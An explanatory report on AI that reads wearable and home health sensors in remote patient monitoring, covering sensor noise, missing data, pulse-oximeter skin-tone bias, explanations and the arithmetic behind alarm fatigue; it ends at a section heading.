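# Explaining and overseeing AI that reads wearable and home health sensors in remote patient monitoring

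## What is remote patient monitoring, and where does AI come into it?

Remote patient monitoring means collecting health readings from patients outside the clinic and having a care team review them. The patient may have high blood pressure, diabetes or heart failure, or may be at home after a transplant or between rounds of cancer treatment. Most of the equipment is familiar, such as a blood pressure cuff, a bathroom scale, a fingertip oxygen meter or a watch. Each device sends its readings wirelessly to a nurse or doctor.

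A remote monitoring programme can run without AI. *Many Medicare Patients Could Lose Access to Remote Monitoring Devices* (Zionts, 2026) describes Dianne Williams, who measures her blood pressure at home in rural Georgia with a cuff that sends the readings to her local doctor and to a nurse elsewhere. The nurse phones her once a month. AI becomes attractive when there are more readings than staff can look at.

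The best figures on use come from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. According to *Billing for Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare* (2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), nearly 1 million enrollees received remote monitoring in 2024, 27% more than in 2023. Payments rose from $15 million in 2019 to $536 million in 2024. About 4,600 medical practices billed for the service routinely, typically for about 70 patients each. An earlier report from the same office found that the most common reasons for monitoring were high blood pressure (55%) and diabetes (16%), according to the law firm AGG's summary, *New OIG Report Suggests Medicare Remote Patient Monitoring Services May Face Increased Government Scrutiny*.

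Lakhan (2026), in *Public Reporting Completeness of Medicare Remote Monitoring Services*, counted 2.17 million 30-day periods of device supply in traditional Medicare during 2024. A practice could bill for a period only if the device had collected data on at least 16 days. If every bill met that condition, the devices collected data on at least 34.7 million patient-days (one patient monitored for one day). The count excludes private Medicare Advantage plans.

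In England, hospital teams look after some people at home through "virtual wards". The charity Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that these wards had 12,725 places and 11,474 patients in January 2026, 13% more patients than a year earlier. Some of these patients probably have no sensor. Greer, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Vital Sign Monitoring in Acutely Unwell Hospital at Home Patients*, note that home teams often take measurements during visits, and that some monitoring equipment the health service bought remains unused.

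### The path of one reading

*Implementing remote patient monitoring in lung transplant care* (El Mokahal, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota for 116 people with transplanted lungs. Half of them live more than 234 miles from the hospital. Each receives an oximeter (a fingertip oxygen meter), a scale, a blood pressure cuff, a spirometer (which measures how much air the lungs can push out) and a tablet computer with a mobile connection.

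Suppose a patient's blood oxygen is 88%. The oximeter sends the reading to the tablet, which sends it to the patient's electronic record. Software compares the reading with a fixed limit of 90% and raises an alert, a message that the patient's data need review. A monitoring nurse opens the alert and follows a written decision tree, which may begin with a phone call. If the patient needs urgent care, the nurse sends them to the nearest emergency department. Otherwise, if the problem is confirmed and is severe or lasting enough, the nurse refers it to a transplant nurse coordinator, who can bring in a transplant physician.

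Only about 2% of the vital-sign submissions triggered a notification. The Mayo team reviewed 470 cases that had been escalated to the transplant staff, and in 342 of them (72.8%) the staff continued monitoring without changing care. The other 128 led to a test, a treatment, an earlier appointment or emergency care. An alert that requires no change in care is called non-actionable, whether or not the reading was correct. Long runs of non-actionable alerts can slow or weaken the response to later ones, which clinicians call alarm fatigue.

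In an Oxford study, Greer and colleagues asked 26 acutely ill patients to wear a chest patch for up to a week. The patch sent data to a tablet, which forwarded it over the mobile network to a hospital server. Staff reviewed graphs of heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen on a dashboard every day. The researchers added no alerts, so staff would not notice a worrying reading until they checked the dashboard, unless the patient called first.

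### The devices and how much data they make

Cuffs, scales, oximeters and thermometers are spot devices, which a patient uses once or twice a day. Each measurement produces one to three numbers. *Symptoms and causes of obstacles in AI-based telemonitoring* describes TIM-HF2, a heart failure trial in which patients recorded their weight, blood pressure, heart rate, blood oxygen, a short heart tracing and a rating of their own wellbeing every day. Even this many readings are easy to store and send, but the patient has to remember to take them. In the Oxford study, patients had to take their own oxygen readings, and 58% of the 12-hour daytime windows contained one. The chest patch recorded heart rate without the patient doing anything, and 89% of the 4-hour windows contained a reading.

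Continuous wearables stay on the body and measure automatically. Chest patches record an electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical activity. Watches mostly use photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and records how much returns. That amount changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through. Hughes, Taylor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Wearable devices and cardiovascular health* that software rebuilds the pulse wave from this light and derives heart rate and blood oxygen from it. Many devices also contain an accelerometer, a motion sensor that counts steps and helps software correct for movement. Some watches can also take an ECG, but only as spot devices, because the wearer has to touch the watch with the other hand. *Wearables for Telemonitoring in ATTR-Amyloidosis* puts a typical recording at 30 seconds.

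The volume of data varies widely between devices. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes, the rate given in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, produces 288 readings a day. The patch in *An Open-Source, Open Data Approach to Activity Classification from Triaxial Accelerometry* samples the ECG 128 times a second and movement 50 times a second in each of three directions, which comes to about 24 million numbers a day. The patch also calculates a heart rate every second, and even those 86,400 daily values are far too many for a nurse to read.

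Hardware quality is also uneven. *Wearable Devices for Remote Monitoring of Chronic Diseases* (Tegegne, 2026) reviewed 61 studies that used 74 devices in total. Only 28 were dedicated medical devices with regulatory approval, while 26 were consumer wellness products without it and 14 were research prototypes.

The third type is implants, meaning pacemakers, defibrillators (which can shock a dangerous rhythm back to normal) and small heart monitors under the skin. They sense the heart continuously, often for years, and send alerts and trend data to the clinic. Pacemaker patients used to need a special monitor at home to send this data. HealthTech's *AI-Powered Healthcare Wearables* (2026) reports that pacemakers can now connect to the patient's phone. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues (2025) rank the signals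 by quality. Wires inside the heart give the cleanest recordings, monitors under the skin pick up more noise from movement, and wearables come last. Antoun and colleagues therefore expect AI to be less precise on wearables.

### Where AI enters

AI here means software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. It can be used at several points on the path.

The earliest step is cleaning the signal. Movement and poor skin contact leave artefacts, which are features of the recording that do not come from the body process being measured. Simple statistics remove some of them. The Oxford system took the median of each 30 seconds of data, so a brief spike had little effect. A trained model can do more. *Feasibility and Safety of Early Cardiac Rehabilitation Using Remote Electrocardiogram Monitoring* describes software for a Korean chest patch that uses one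 neural network both to filter out noise and to find abnormal rhythms in the recorded ECG.

Watches and implants often detect events, such as an irregular heartbeat, on the device itself. They can then respond without a connection, but the model has to be small enough not to drain the battery. Also, if software on a patch discards a stretch of signal as noise and sends only the rest, nobody who receives the data can recover the discarded part.

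Risk scoring estimates how likely a patient is to get worse. It usually runs on a cloud server because it draws on several devices and on days or weeks of history. *Artificial intelligence-based remote monitoring for chronic heart failure* describes the design of SMART-CARE, a heart failure study that works this way. One program turns the raw sensor streams into clinical events, machine-learning services make predictions, and another program manages the alerts and responses. Risk scores can also use data from implants. Antoun and colleagues describe a neural network that used daily transmissions from defibrillators to predict, up to 30 days ahead, whether the device would need to treat a dangerous heart rhythm.

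Software can also triage readings or alerts, sorting them by how soon someone must act. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, a system that does this with a large language model. For each reading from a cuff, oximeter or scale, the model retrieves the patient's diagnoses, medicines and earlier readings from the health record. It then assigns one of four levels: contact the patient within 60 minutes, contact them within 24 hours, review within 14 days, or do nothing. The median reading takes 94.5 seconds and costs 34 cents. Because this work needs the full health record and a large model, it should run on servers.

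The last point where AI comes in is the written summary. *How artificial intelligence could improve the diagnosis and management*, on chronic lung disease, proposes that AI combine a patient's home measurements into one overview for the clinician. This is needed more in remote monitoring than on a ward, because a ward nurse can see the patient, while a clinician reading a remote alert has only what the system sends. Summaries are also produced on servers, and mistakes in them are hard to notice without opening the underlying readings.

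### Fixed rules and learned scores

Many of these systems still use fixed rules to raise alerts. *Careology Shows How Remote Monitoring Works in 4 Very Different "Rooms"* (Caffrey, 2026) describes a programme in Cincinnati for people at home after CAR T-cell therapy, a cancer treatment made from re-engineered immune cells. Fever after this treatment can be the first sign of a dangerous reaction. A patch sends the patient's temperature every 10 minutes. At 100.4 °F (38 °C), the system logs a fever, tells the patient to call and alerts the nurse.

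That alert needs no separate explanation, because the nurse can see the temperature and the limit and can check the reading with a thermometer. The rule doesn't identify the cause of the fever, so a clinician still has to work that out.

Hughes and colleagues summarise LINK-HF, a study of 100 people recently in hospital with heart failure. A chest patch measured activity, ECG, skin impedance (the skin's resistance to a small current) and temperature, and a machine-learning model checked these readings for signs of a coming readmission. Its alerts came 6.5 days before readmission. But this kind of model combines many measurements into one score, using weights learned from data. A nurse who sees only the score cannot tell whether the patient has stopped walking, the heart rate has crept up or the patch has come loose.

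One reason to use a score is that fixed limits treat everyone alike. Krieger (2026), in *From continuous signals to accountable care*, points out that a systolic blood pressure of 105 may suit one older person and be dangerously low for another. A fall from 5,000 steps a day to 2,500 can matter even though neither number is alarming alone. Krieger proposes judging each patient against their own baseline and looking for several signals moving together, but this approach has not yet been tested in patients.

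A rule can do part of this. The Mayo programme raised an alert when the amount of air a patient could blow out in one second fell 10% below that patient's own baseline. Such a rule is easy to explain but needs upkeep, and staff reset the baseline in 16 cases. The case for learned scores over rules is stronger when many signals must be combined over many days, but that is also when the reason for an alert is hardest for a reader to see.

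Sensitivity and specificity measure the accuracy of both rules and scores. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The LINK-HF model had a sensitivity of 76% to 88% and a specificity of 85%.

Neither figure is enough for a nurse to judge how far to trust an alert. She also needs the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, which depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a score with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity runs on 1,000 patient-days, 10 of which come before a real deterioration. It flags 8 of those 10 days and about 149 of the other 990, so only around 5% of its alerts are true.

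Watches can do much better on this measure, partly because they flag so few people. In the Apple Heart Study, 0.52% of some 419,000 participants received an irregular-rhythm notification, and these notifications had a positive predictive value of 84% for atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. A similar study of Fitbit devices reported 98%.

### Explanation and oversight

An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output for a particular patient. Nurses are the first to need one, because they have to decide whom to call and what to ask. It may be enough to tell them that weight is up and activity is down since Monday. A physician about to change a dose wants to know whether the patient really gained weight or somebody else stood on the scale. Patients may have to act on the alert themselves, sometimes at night and far from a hospital, so they need the reason in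 plain words. Developers use explanations to find faults, such as a model that responds to a loose patch. A regulator deciding whether to allow the product on the market has to judge how it behaves across many patients, so an explanation of one alert is of limited use.

Oversight is how people check, correct and take responsibility for what the system does. Krieger describes an alert as a request for attention, not a diagnosis, and wants four things settled before any system goes live: who receives the alert, how quickly they must review it, what would confirm or refute it, and what happens next. *Remote Patient Monitoring and the Need for a New Care Model* describes a common arrangement in which software passes selected signals to nurses, and physicians handle only uncertain diagnoses and changes of treatment.

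All of this depends on staff having time to look at the data. The Cincinnati practice is starting slowly and expects about 50 patients in its first year. Kimberly Shyu, chief product officer of Careology, which supplies the software, told Caffrey's conference audience that the tools will not work if staff are "not actively looking at the dashboard".

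## How do noisy and missing sensor readings mislead a model?

The dashboard shows numbers that software calculates from a raw signal. At home that signal is often poor or missing, because patients walk about, sleep on the arm wearing the watch, or forget to charge it. A model that receives only these numbers treats good and bad readings alike.

### Where the errors come from

A watch detects the pulse from very small changes in the light that returns from the skin. Wang (2026) explains in *CITRUS*, a thesis on smart rings, that movement changes both the sensor's contact with the skin and the path the light takes. These changes often repeat about as fast as a heart beats, so a filter that keeps only plausible pulse rates also keeps much of the noise from movement.

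Bent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*, tested six devices on 53 volunteers who also wore an ECG patch for comparison. The average error was 30% higher during activity than at rest, though devices differed widely. The Apple Watch 4's error rose from 4.4 beats per minute at rest to 4.6 during walking, while the Xiaomi Miband 3's rose from 10.2 to 13.8. On several devices, typing caused errors almost as large as walking did.

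Movement is still the main problem with newer devices. Wang's ring had an average error of 2.6 beats a minute when wearers kept still and 10.9 when they squatted, strode or shook their heads. Medical certification doesn't remove the problem. *Analysis of a Medically Certified, Wrist-Worn Sensor* reports poor heart-rate accuracy during moderate activity in people with heart failure or coronary artery disease.

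An ECG patch records voltages of about a thousandth of a volt between electrodes on the skin. Stretched skin or a tug on an electrode adds another voltage that makes the trace drift, and tense chest muscles add a fast jitter. An electrode that comes off leaves a flat line, which a crude program can misread as a pause in the heartbeat. In *Consumer Wearable Devices for Activity Monitoring Among Individuals After a Stroke*, researchers got unreliable heart data from a chest strap and suspected that the electrodes had dried, the strap had slipped during the day or the Bluetooth link was poor.

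A bathroom scale rarely gives a noisy signal, but it can weigh the wrong thing. Suppose software raises an alert when a heart failure patient gains 2 kg in three days, because retained fluid adds weight. A winter coat and boots can also add 2 kg, and a spouse who steps on the scale may be 2 kg heavier than the patient. Checks on signal quality won't catch these errors, because the scale has measured correctly. Software can easily reject a jump of 15 kg overnight, but a 2 kg difference between spouses looks like the fluid gain that the rule is meant to detect.

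### A walk that looks like a fast pulse

When a patient with a pulse of 78 beats a minute walks at 110 steps a minute, the light signal from their watch contains both rhythms. A simple algorithm splits a few seconds of the signal into its component frequencies and takes the strongest as the pulse. If the steps shake the sensor hard enough, the strongest frequency is that of the steps, and the watch reports a pulse of 110. A monitoring programme with a limit of 100 then raises an alert even though the heart is beating normally.

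Bent and colleagues call this signal crossover. In their tests, walking tended to push the reading above the true pulse, and typing pushed it below. *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data* gives the same explanation for Fitbit errors.

The accelerometer in the same watch reveals the mistake because it registers movement but not blood flow. Its signal has a peak at 1.83 Hz and none at 1.30 Hz. The 1.83 Hz peak in the light signal therefore comes from walking, and the 1.30 Hz peak is the pulse, which is 1.30 × 60 = 78 beats per minute.

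*Harmonic Sum-based Method for Heart Rate Estimation using PPG Signals* (2016) describes a way to make this comparison by calculation. Pulses and strides aren't smooth waves, so each also produces peaks at multiples of its basic rate. For this patient, the peaks are at 1.30, 2.60 and 3.90 Hz for the heart, and 1.83, 3.67 and 5.50 Hz for the steps. The method takes the movement rate from the accelerometer, holds it fixed and fits both series to the light signal at once, so the pulse is the only rate it has to find.

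The check can fail on a steep hill, where the patient's pulse may really be 110 and the two sensors agree even though the pulse reading is correct. Timing helps distinguish a real pulse from a false one. A real pulse climbs over many beats and takes a minute or more to settle after the walk, while a reading that has locked on to the steps jumps up when the walk starts and drops when it stops.

Crossover can also hide an illness. Suppose the patient walks for two of 16 waking hours, and the watch reports 110 during those hours and 78 for the rest, which gives a daily average of 82. Then the patient falls ill and stays in a chair, and the true pulse rises to 82 all day. The average is still 82, so a model that uses daily averages can't detect the rise.

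### Missing readings

Bent and colleagues report that a wearable can lose data when its sensor doesn't touch the skin or when its own quality filter deletes a stretch with too much movement. At rest, the Fitbit Charge 2 was missing 18.7% of the expected values and the Apple Watch 4 was missing 2.7%. The two research-grade devices in the study delivered exactly one value a second because their software resampled the data or interpolated between values. Their files therefore look complete, and the researchers couldn't count the gaps.

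Many standard methods for handling gaps assume that data are missing at random, which roughly means that a value's chance of being missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Home monitoring easily breaks this assumption. A patient with a fever may take off an itchy patch, and one who is too breathless to stand won't step on the scale. Other gaps occur only because the watch was charging. It is hard to measure how many gaps come from illness, because the readings that would show it are missing.

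Most models need a number for every time step, so someone has to decide how to fill in missing readings. Suppose a patient's resting pulse is 72 on Monday. They develop a chest infection, leave their watch off from Tuesday to Thursday, and get a reading of 92 when they wear it again on Friday.

- Carrying the last value forward gives 72, 72 and 72. The model receives three calm days at the start of an infection.
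- Using the patient's long-term average gives much the same result.
- Drawing a straight line gives 77, 82 and 87. This looks more sensible, but nobody can draw the line until Friday.

If a team fills gaps in old records with a straight line between readings and trains a model on them, the filled-in value for Tuesday already contains information from Friday. The model will then do better in testing than it can with live patients.

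A team can instead leave the gap and give the model a second input that marks which values are missing. The model may then learn that missing watch readings often come before a hospital admission, which is useful. But that link depends on people's habits. A new watch with a longer battery life would change how often healthy patients take it off, which would change the model's scores.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

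A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each the blood absorbs. Skin pigment interferes with this estimate. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports experiments on live pigs in which pigment made the red-light signal, and therefore the device's output, respond less to changes in oxygen. Based on modelling of published results, *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) links the error to light sources that emit a mix of wavelengths and proposes single-colour ones.

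In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that England's health service had given to Covid patients to use at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with oxygen measured in arterial blood, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of judging it by eye or by ethnicity. At the same true oxygen level, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin.

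Even a small error can matter because the Covid scheme told patients to seek help at a reading of 94% or lower, and many readings fall near that line. When true oxygen was 92% or lower, the oximeters still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases on darker skin, depending on the device, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin. False alerts were less common on darker skin.

These patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in their fingers may have made the errors worse than they would be at home. But laboratory studies of healthy volunteers found errors in the same direction. Martin and colleagues advise clinicians to trust trends over single readings, particularly for patients with darker skin. Trends can also mislead, because all five device models read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, so they show a smaller fall in oxygen than the real one.

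A biased reading also affects anything software calculates from it. Sleep clinics often count breathing events partly by the drop in oxygen that follows. According to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), this method detected about 20% fewer of the events visible in airflow among Black participants than among white ones. Heart rate from a watch seems less vulnerable, probably because it depends on the timing of the pulse rather than a comparison of two colours of light. Bent and colleagues found no overall effect of skin tone on heart-rate error, but they had only about nine people in each skin-tone group.

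The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) recommends testing the devices on at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone groups. The current international standard calls for 10 people and doesn't mention skin tone. Under the draft, a device that performs comparably across skin tones could be labeled as such.

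Martin and colleagues think the draft's pass mark is too lenient. It would accept a 1.5-point difference between light and dark skin, which is about the largest gap they measured, and the devices they tested missed many more cases on dark skin. The draft also leaves out general wellness products, as Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* points out, and many consumer devices fall into that group. Guidance also doesn't bind manufacturers. The FDA recommended diverse testing in 2013, yet only 25% of its clearance summaries since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour, according to a study that Sleep Review reported.

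Progress since then has been slow. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the document on an "Under Construction" list, below both of the agency's priority lists. In October 2026 it moved up to the second-tier priorities for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), but it was still a draft.

Manufacturers have meanwhile released new products. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) gives the company's figure of 1.6% error across diverse skin tones, and 3BL Media's *Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse* similarly announces more consistent readings. The Philips figure is a root-mean-square error, which Martin and colleagues found too blunt to show differences in missed cases. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page advises people at home not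 to rely only on the device and to track their symptoms as well.

### Defences and the data they cost

Many wearables already have the sensors for a cross-check. Of the studies Tegegne reviewed, 64% used an accelerometer and 30% a PPG sensor, and wristbands often contained both. Wang's ring system, whose movement tests used recordings from 31 people, shows how the defences work in sequence.

For each short window of signal, the system first uses the accelerometer to find the moments with the least movement. It then lists about 140 possible pulse rates from those moments, including half and double each likely value. Without the accelerometer, the average error during movement rose from 10.7 to 11.8 beats a minute.

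A small neural network then ranks the candidate pulse rates. Another step compares each window with the one before, penalizing candidates for weak evidence and for a large jump from the previous pulse. If the strongest candidate is 144 but the pulse has been near 72, the software can stay at 72. This step cut the error during movement from 12.9 to 10.9. But when the true pulse changed by 3 to 5 beats between windows, the error rose from 8.6 to 11.5 because the software smoothed away a real change.

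Wang also ran a control version that received no sensor signal and could only guess from the pulse rates in its training data. Its error during movement was 13.2 beats a minute, not much worse than the full system's. During hard movement the light signal adds little, and the most useful thing the software can do is detect this and withhold the reading.

A heart-rate model needs a signal-quality score to show when its estimates are unreliable. Wang trained a second model to predict how reliable each estimate was from the quality of the light signal, the spread of the candidate heart rates and the disagreement between estimation methods. Given one window with an error above 10 beats per minute and one with a smaller error, the score ranked them correctly about 90% of the time. Adding accelerometer data didn't improve the score's accuracy.

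The final step chooses between three actions: report the new value, repeat the last trusted one, or report nothing. A setting controls how readily the system gives up on a window. The results for the ring at four settings were:

| Movement windows reported | All windows reported | Average error during movement (beats a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 9.99 |
| 87% | 97% | 9.23 |
| 36% | 74% | 3.24 |
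| 9% | 14% | 1.65 |

Discarding a few bad windows barely reduces the error. The error falls a lot only when the system reports nothing for most of the time that the wearer is moving. Wang found the same pattern in wrist recordings from 15 other people, where reporting only 31% of movement windows cut the error from about 12.7 to 4.1. These figures count repeated values as reported, but those values are old readings carried forward, the same method that produced three calm days in the example above.

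The discarded data are not a random sample either. A system like this stops reporting during exertion, when a clinician might most want to know how a weak heart responds. Irregular heartbeats could be a bigger problem because they make the pulse jump from one window to the next and the methods disagree, which are also signs of a bad signal. Wang tested only healthy adults and lists irregular rhythms as untested, so a programme that follows heart patients should check how much of each patient's data its filter rejects. Wang also warns that a quality threshold set on one device may not suit another.

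Bad readings are easier to guard against on devices that take single measurements, such as scales, because the software can ask the patient to repeat them. Weighing the patient again without a coat settles most doubts about a scale reading.

### What this does to explanations

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still mislead the nurse who reads it. Suppose a risk score goes up for the patient on the walk. An attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it moved the output, marks the half hour at 110 beats a minute. The attribution is faithful, because the model did use that half hour, and plausible, because a raised pulse is a familiar warning sign. But the readings from that half hour contain footsteps, and the explanation doesn't show that.

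Filled-in values cause the same problem. The patient with the chest infection might get a low risk score mainly because of three days of steady values at 72 that nobody measured.

Some explanation methods also add artificial values when they remove part of the signal, fill the gap, and check whether the output changes. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, point out that filling the gap with a heart rate of zero could change the output merely because the training data contained no such value. They instead use a baseline derived from the average of the training data, though a different baseline could produce a different explanation.

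The display therefore has to show the quality of the data next to the explanation. The FDA's draft recommends that oximeters indicate when the signal is inadequate and when a reading is more than 30 seconds old. A remote dashboard needs similar indicators. For the walking patient, it could show "110, matches step rate, last reliable reading 78". It should also show how much of a score's input was actually measured. In the Oxford study, 42% of the daytime windows had no oxygen reading, so a score that used oxygen would often have relied on an old or invented value.

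For the patient with the infection, the line on the graph should stop on Monday night, with a note that the watch is off. A nurse who sees the gap on Wednesday then has a reason to phone, which an unbroken line at 72 would not give her.

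## Why do monitoring systems raise so many alerts that need no action?

Even with clean and complete readings, a monitoring system would raise many alerts that need no action, because most of its patients are stable on any given day.

### The arithmetic of rare events

In the earlier example, where 10 of 1,000 patients deteriorated on a given day, only about 5% of alerts were correct for a score with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Raising both figures to 90% helps little. Nurses then receive 108 alerts, 9 for patients who are deteriorating and 99 for patients who are not, which is a positive predictive value of 8%.

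Catching the tenth patient would raise the positive predictive value only to 9%. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alerts from 99 to about 10 and raise the positive predictive value to about 48%.

A device that does well in a study can do badly in a general programme if the condition is rarer there. In *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*, 135 patients with an implanted heart monitor also wore an external ECG recorder. The monitor flagged all 39 patients (29%) who had atrial fibrillation and 16 of the 96 who did not, so 71% of the people it flagged had the condition. In a group where only 1% had it, the same monitor would flag 10 true cases and 165 false ones per 1,000 people, so fewer than 6% of the people it flagged would have the condition.

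These sums assume one check per patient per day, but monitoring software may check every hour. If each check has a specificity of 99%, a stable patient has a 79% chance (0.99^24) of getting through 24 independent checks without a false alert, which leaves a 21% chance of at least one false alert each day. Across the 990 stable patients, nurses would receive about 238 false alerts a day instead of 10. To bring the daily risk back to 1% per patient, each hourly check would need a specificity of 99.96%. If the software checks five vital signs every hour, each against its own limit with 99% specificity, the daily risk rises to 70%.

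Real checks aren't independent, because a patient whose pulse is 101 at two o'clock will probably have a pulse near 101 at three. So the false alerts cluster in a few patients, but the expected total is still 238.

### Fixed, personal and learned limits

Specificity depends on which readings the software treats as abnormal. *The Novel Data Collection and Analytics Tools for Remote Patient Monitoring*, the protocol of a heart failure trial, lists typical fixed limits. The software raises an alert if systolic blood pressure goes above 200 or below 80, heart rate goes above 150, or the patient gains more than 3 pounds in a day or 5 pounds in three days. A nurse must deal with every alert within 24 hours, and the team can adjust the limits for each patient. Stable patients will rarely cross limits this wide, but neither will a patient whose systolic pressure drops from 150 to 95.

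Small changes to alert limits can set off many more alerts. *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms* tried different limits on recordings from patients in hospital-at-home programmes, whose median breathing rate was about 19 breaths a minute. Lowering the upper breathing limit from 25 to 20 raised the number of time windows that set off an alert by 121%. Raising the lower oxygen limit from 91% to 92% increased it by 33%. Some of the differences between light and dark skin that Martin and colleagues measured in pulse oximeters were at least as large as that one-point change.

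A personal limit, like the Mayo programme's rule for lung function, is based on the patient's own baseline. The software might calculate the patient's average resting pulse over the past few weeks and how much it usually varies, then raise an alert when a reading falls well outside that range.

The weakness of a personal baseline is that it can include the effects of an illness. *AI on the Pulse* (Gabrielli, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose home blood pressure was steady but constantly in the range that ordinary limits mark as concerning or abnormal. The model adapts to that level as the patient's normal, which spares the nurse the same alert every day. But if the pressure is high and untreated, it continues to damage the arteries even when it is steady.

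Slow changes can go undetected in the same way. Suppose software compares today's weight with the average of the previous 14 days and raises an alert when the difference reaches 2 kg. A heart failure patient who retains 0.2 kg of fluid a day gains 6 kg in a month, but the average rises too and stays about 1.5 kg behind, so the software never raises an alert. A programme can guard against both problems by keeping a fixed outer limit, or by having a clinician approve the baseline and any change to it.

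Tests of tailored limits in hospitals have had mixed results. The review *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* describes a simulation on data from 39 surgical patients. The original limits gave 0.49 alarms per patient-day and detected 39% of complications in the 24 hours before they occurred. The simulation also tested alternative strategies, including six ways of personalising the limits. Only one strategy, which used lower limits for heart and breathing rate at night, did better by itself on a score combining alarm rate and early detection. A combination of strategies detected 61% of complications, with 0.59 alarms per patient-day.

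A Danish emergency department tried matching alarm limits to the urgency of each patient's condition. According to *Triage specific patient monitoring greatly impacts the number of alarming events*, this would have cut alarms among very urgent patients from 1,433 to 450 but raised them among non-urgent patients from 1,844 to 5,661.

A learned anomaly detector has no explicit limit for each vital sign. Gabrielli and colleagues' detector tracks heart rate, breathing, oxygen, blood pressure, steps, sleep and the room the patient is in. For each sequence of 16 readings, it predicts the last eight from the first eight and from context such as physical activity, and raises an alert when the measurements differ greatly from the predictions. A pulse of 110 is more likely to raise an alert when the patient is sitting in an armchair than during a brisk walk.

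The system was tested at home on six older people with early neurological disease. A senior geriatrician judged 32 alerts, accepting 30 (94%) as real and attributing the other two to sensor faults. On a scale from 0 to 5, the geriatrician rated the alerts about 3 for significance but only 2.0 to 2.4 for criticality. Nobody searched the rest of the data for events the system had missed, so the test did not measure sensitivity.

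A detector that predicts each reading from recent ones flags unusual readings, which are not always dangerous. A wedding, a new medicine or a bad night can all make a patient's readings hard to predict. The detector can also miss a dangerous change, which may be worse. If a patient's pulse rises slowly over several days, each reading is close to the one before, and the detector may not flag any of them.

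### How alarm fatigue develops

A nurse who checks 108 alerts and finds 9 that matter soon learns that most alerts can wait. Most research on the resulting alarm fatigue comes from hospitals.

Researchers disagree about whether alarm fatigue comes from overload, where people get more signals than they can attend to, or desensitisation, where people stop reacting to a signal they have met many times. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, interviewed 27 intensive care nurses in China and favour overload. New nurses often couldn't tell which machine was sounding. With experience they learned to recognise alarms by tone and colour, but night shifts, multitasking and constant false alarms could still lead them to ignore alarms or cut corners. One nurse had seen colleagues switch off blood pressure monitoring to keep the machine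 quiet.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, found signs of both among 20 Australian junior doctors discussing pop-up alerts in electronic records. They describe fatigue at four stages. A doctor may fail to notice the alert, read only part of it, assume from memory that it doesn't matter, or close it out of habit.

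A quick dismissal isn't proof of fatigue, though. Some of these doctors recognised an alert from its layout and felt they had dealt with it properly. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) also warns against using the override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss, to measure inattention. Staff may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because they already know about the problem. The paper recommends also tracking response time, the reasons for overrides and patient outcomes.

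*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier intensive care research that counted about 820 alarms per patient a day and found that more than 80% of alarms needed no action. Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which over 60% of alarms got no timely response. They also cite 98 alarm-related injuries, 80 of them fatal, that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recorded between January 2009 and June 2012. The count doesn't show how many of these injuries resulted from alarm fatigue.

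Training helps a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before receiving a manual on handling them and 46.9% afterwards.

Some of this probably carries over to home monitoring, but remote alerts usually wait in a list instead of sounding at the bedside, and staff have to open the record or make a phone call to check a doubtful reading. Fatigue might show up as a growing backlog, or as alerts that staff close after a glance.

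Alert fatigue could greatly affect patients even if the software stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software catches 90% of deteriorations and nurses act on 95% of its true alerts. The programme then responds to about 86% of deteriorations. If fatigue reduces the share that nurses act on to 60%, the programme responds to only 54%. A system that caught 80% but raised fewer alerts, so that nurses still acted on 95% of the true ones, would allow a response to 76%. No study in this section measured how much a remote nurse's response weakens as alerts accumulate, which a programme would need to know to decide how much sensitivity to give up for fewer alerts.

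### What home programmes have counted

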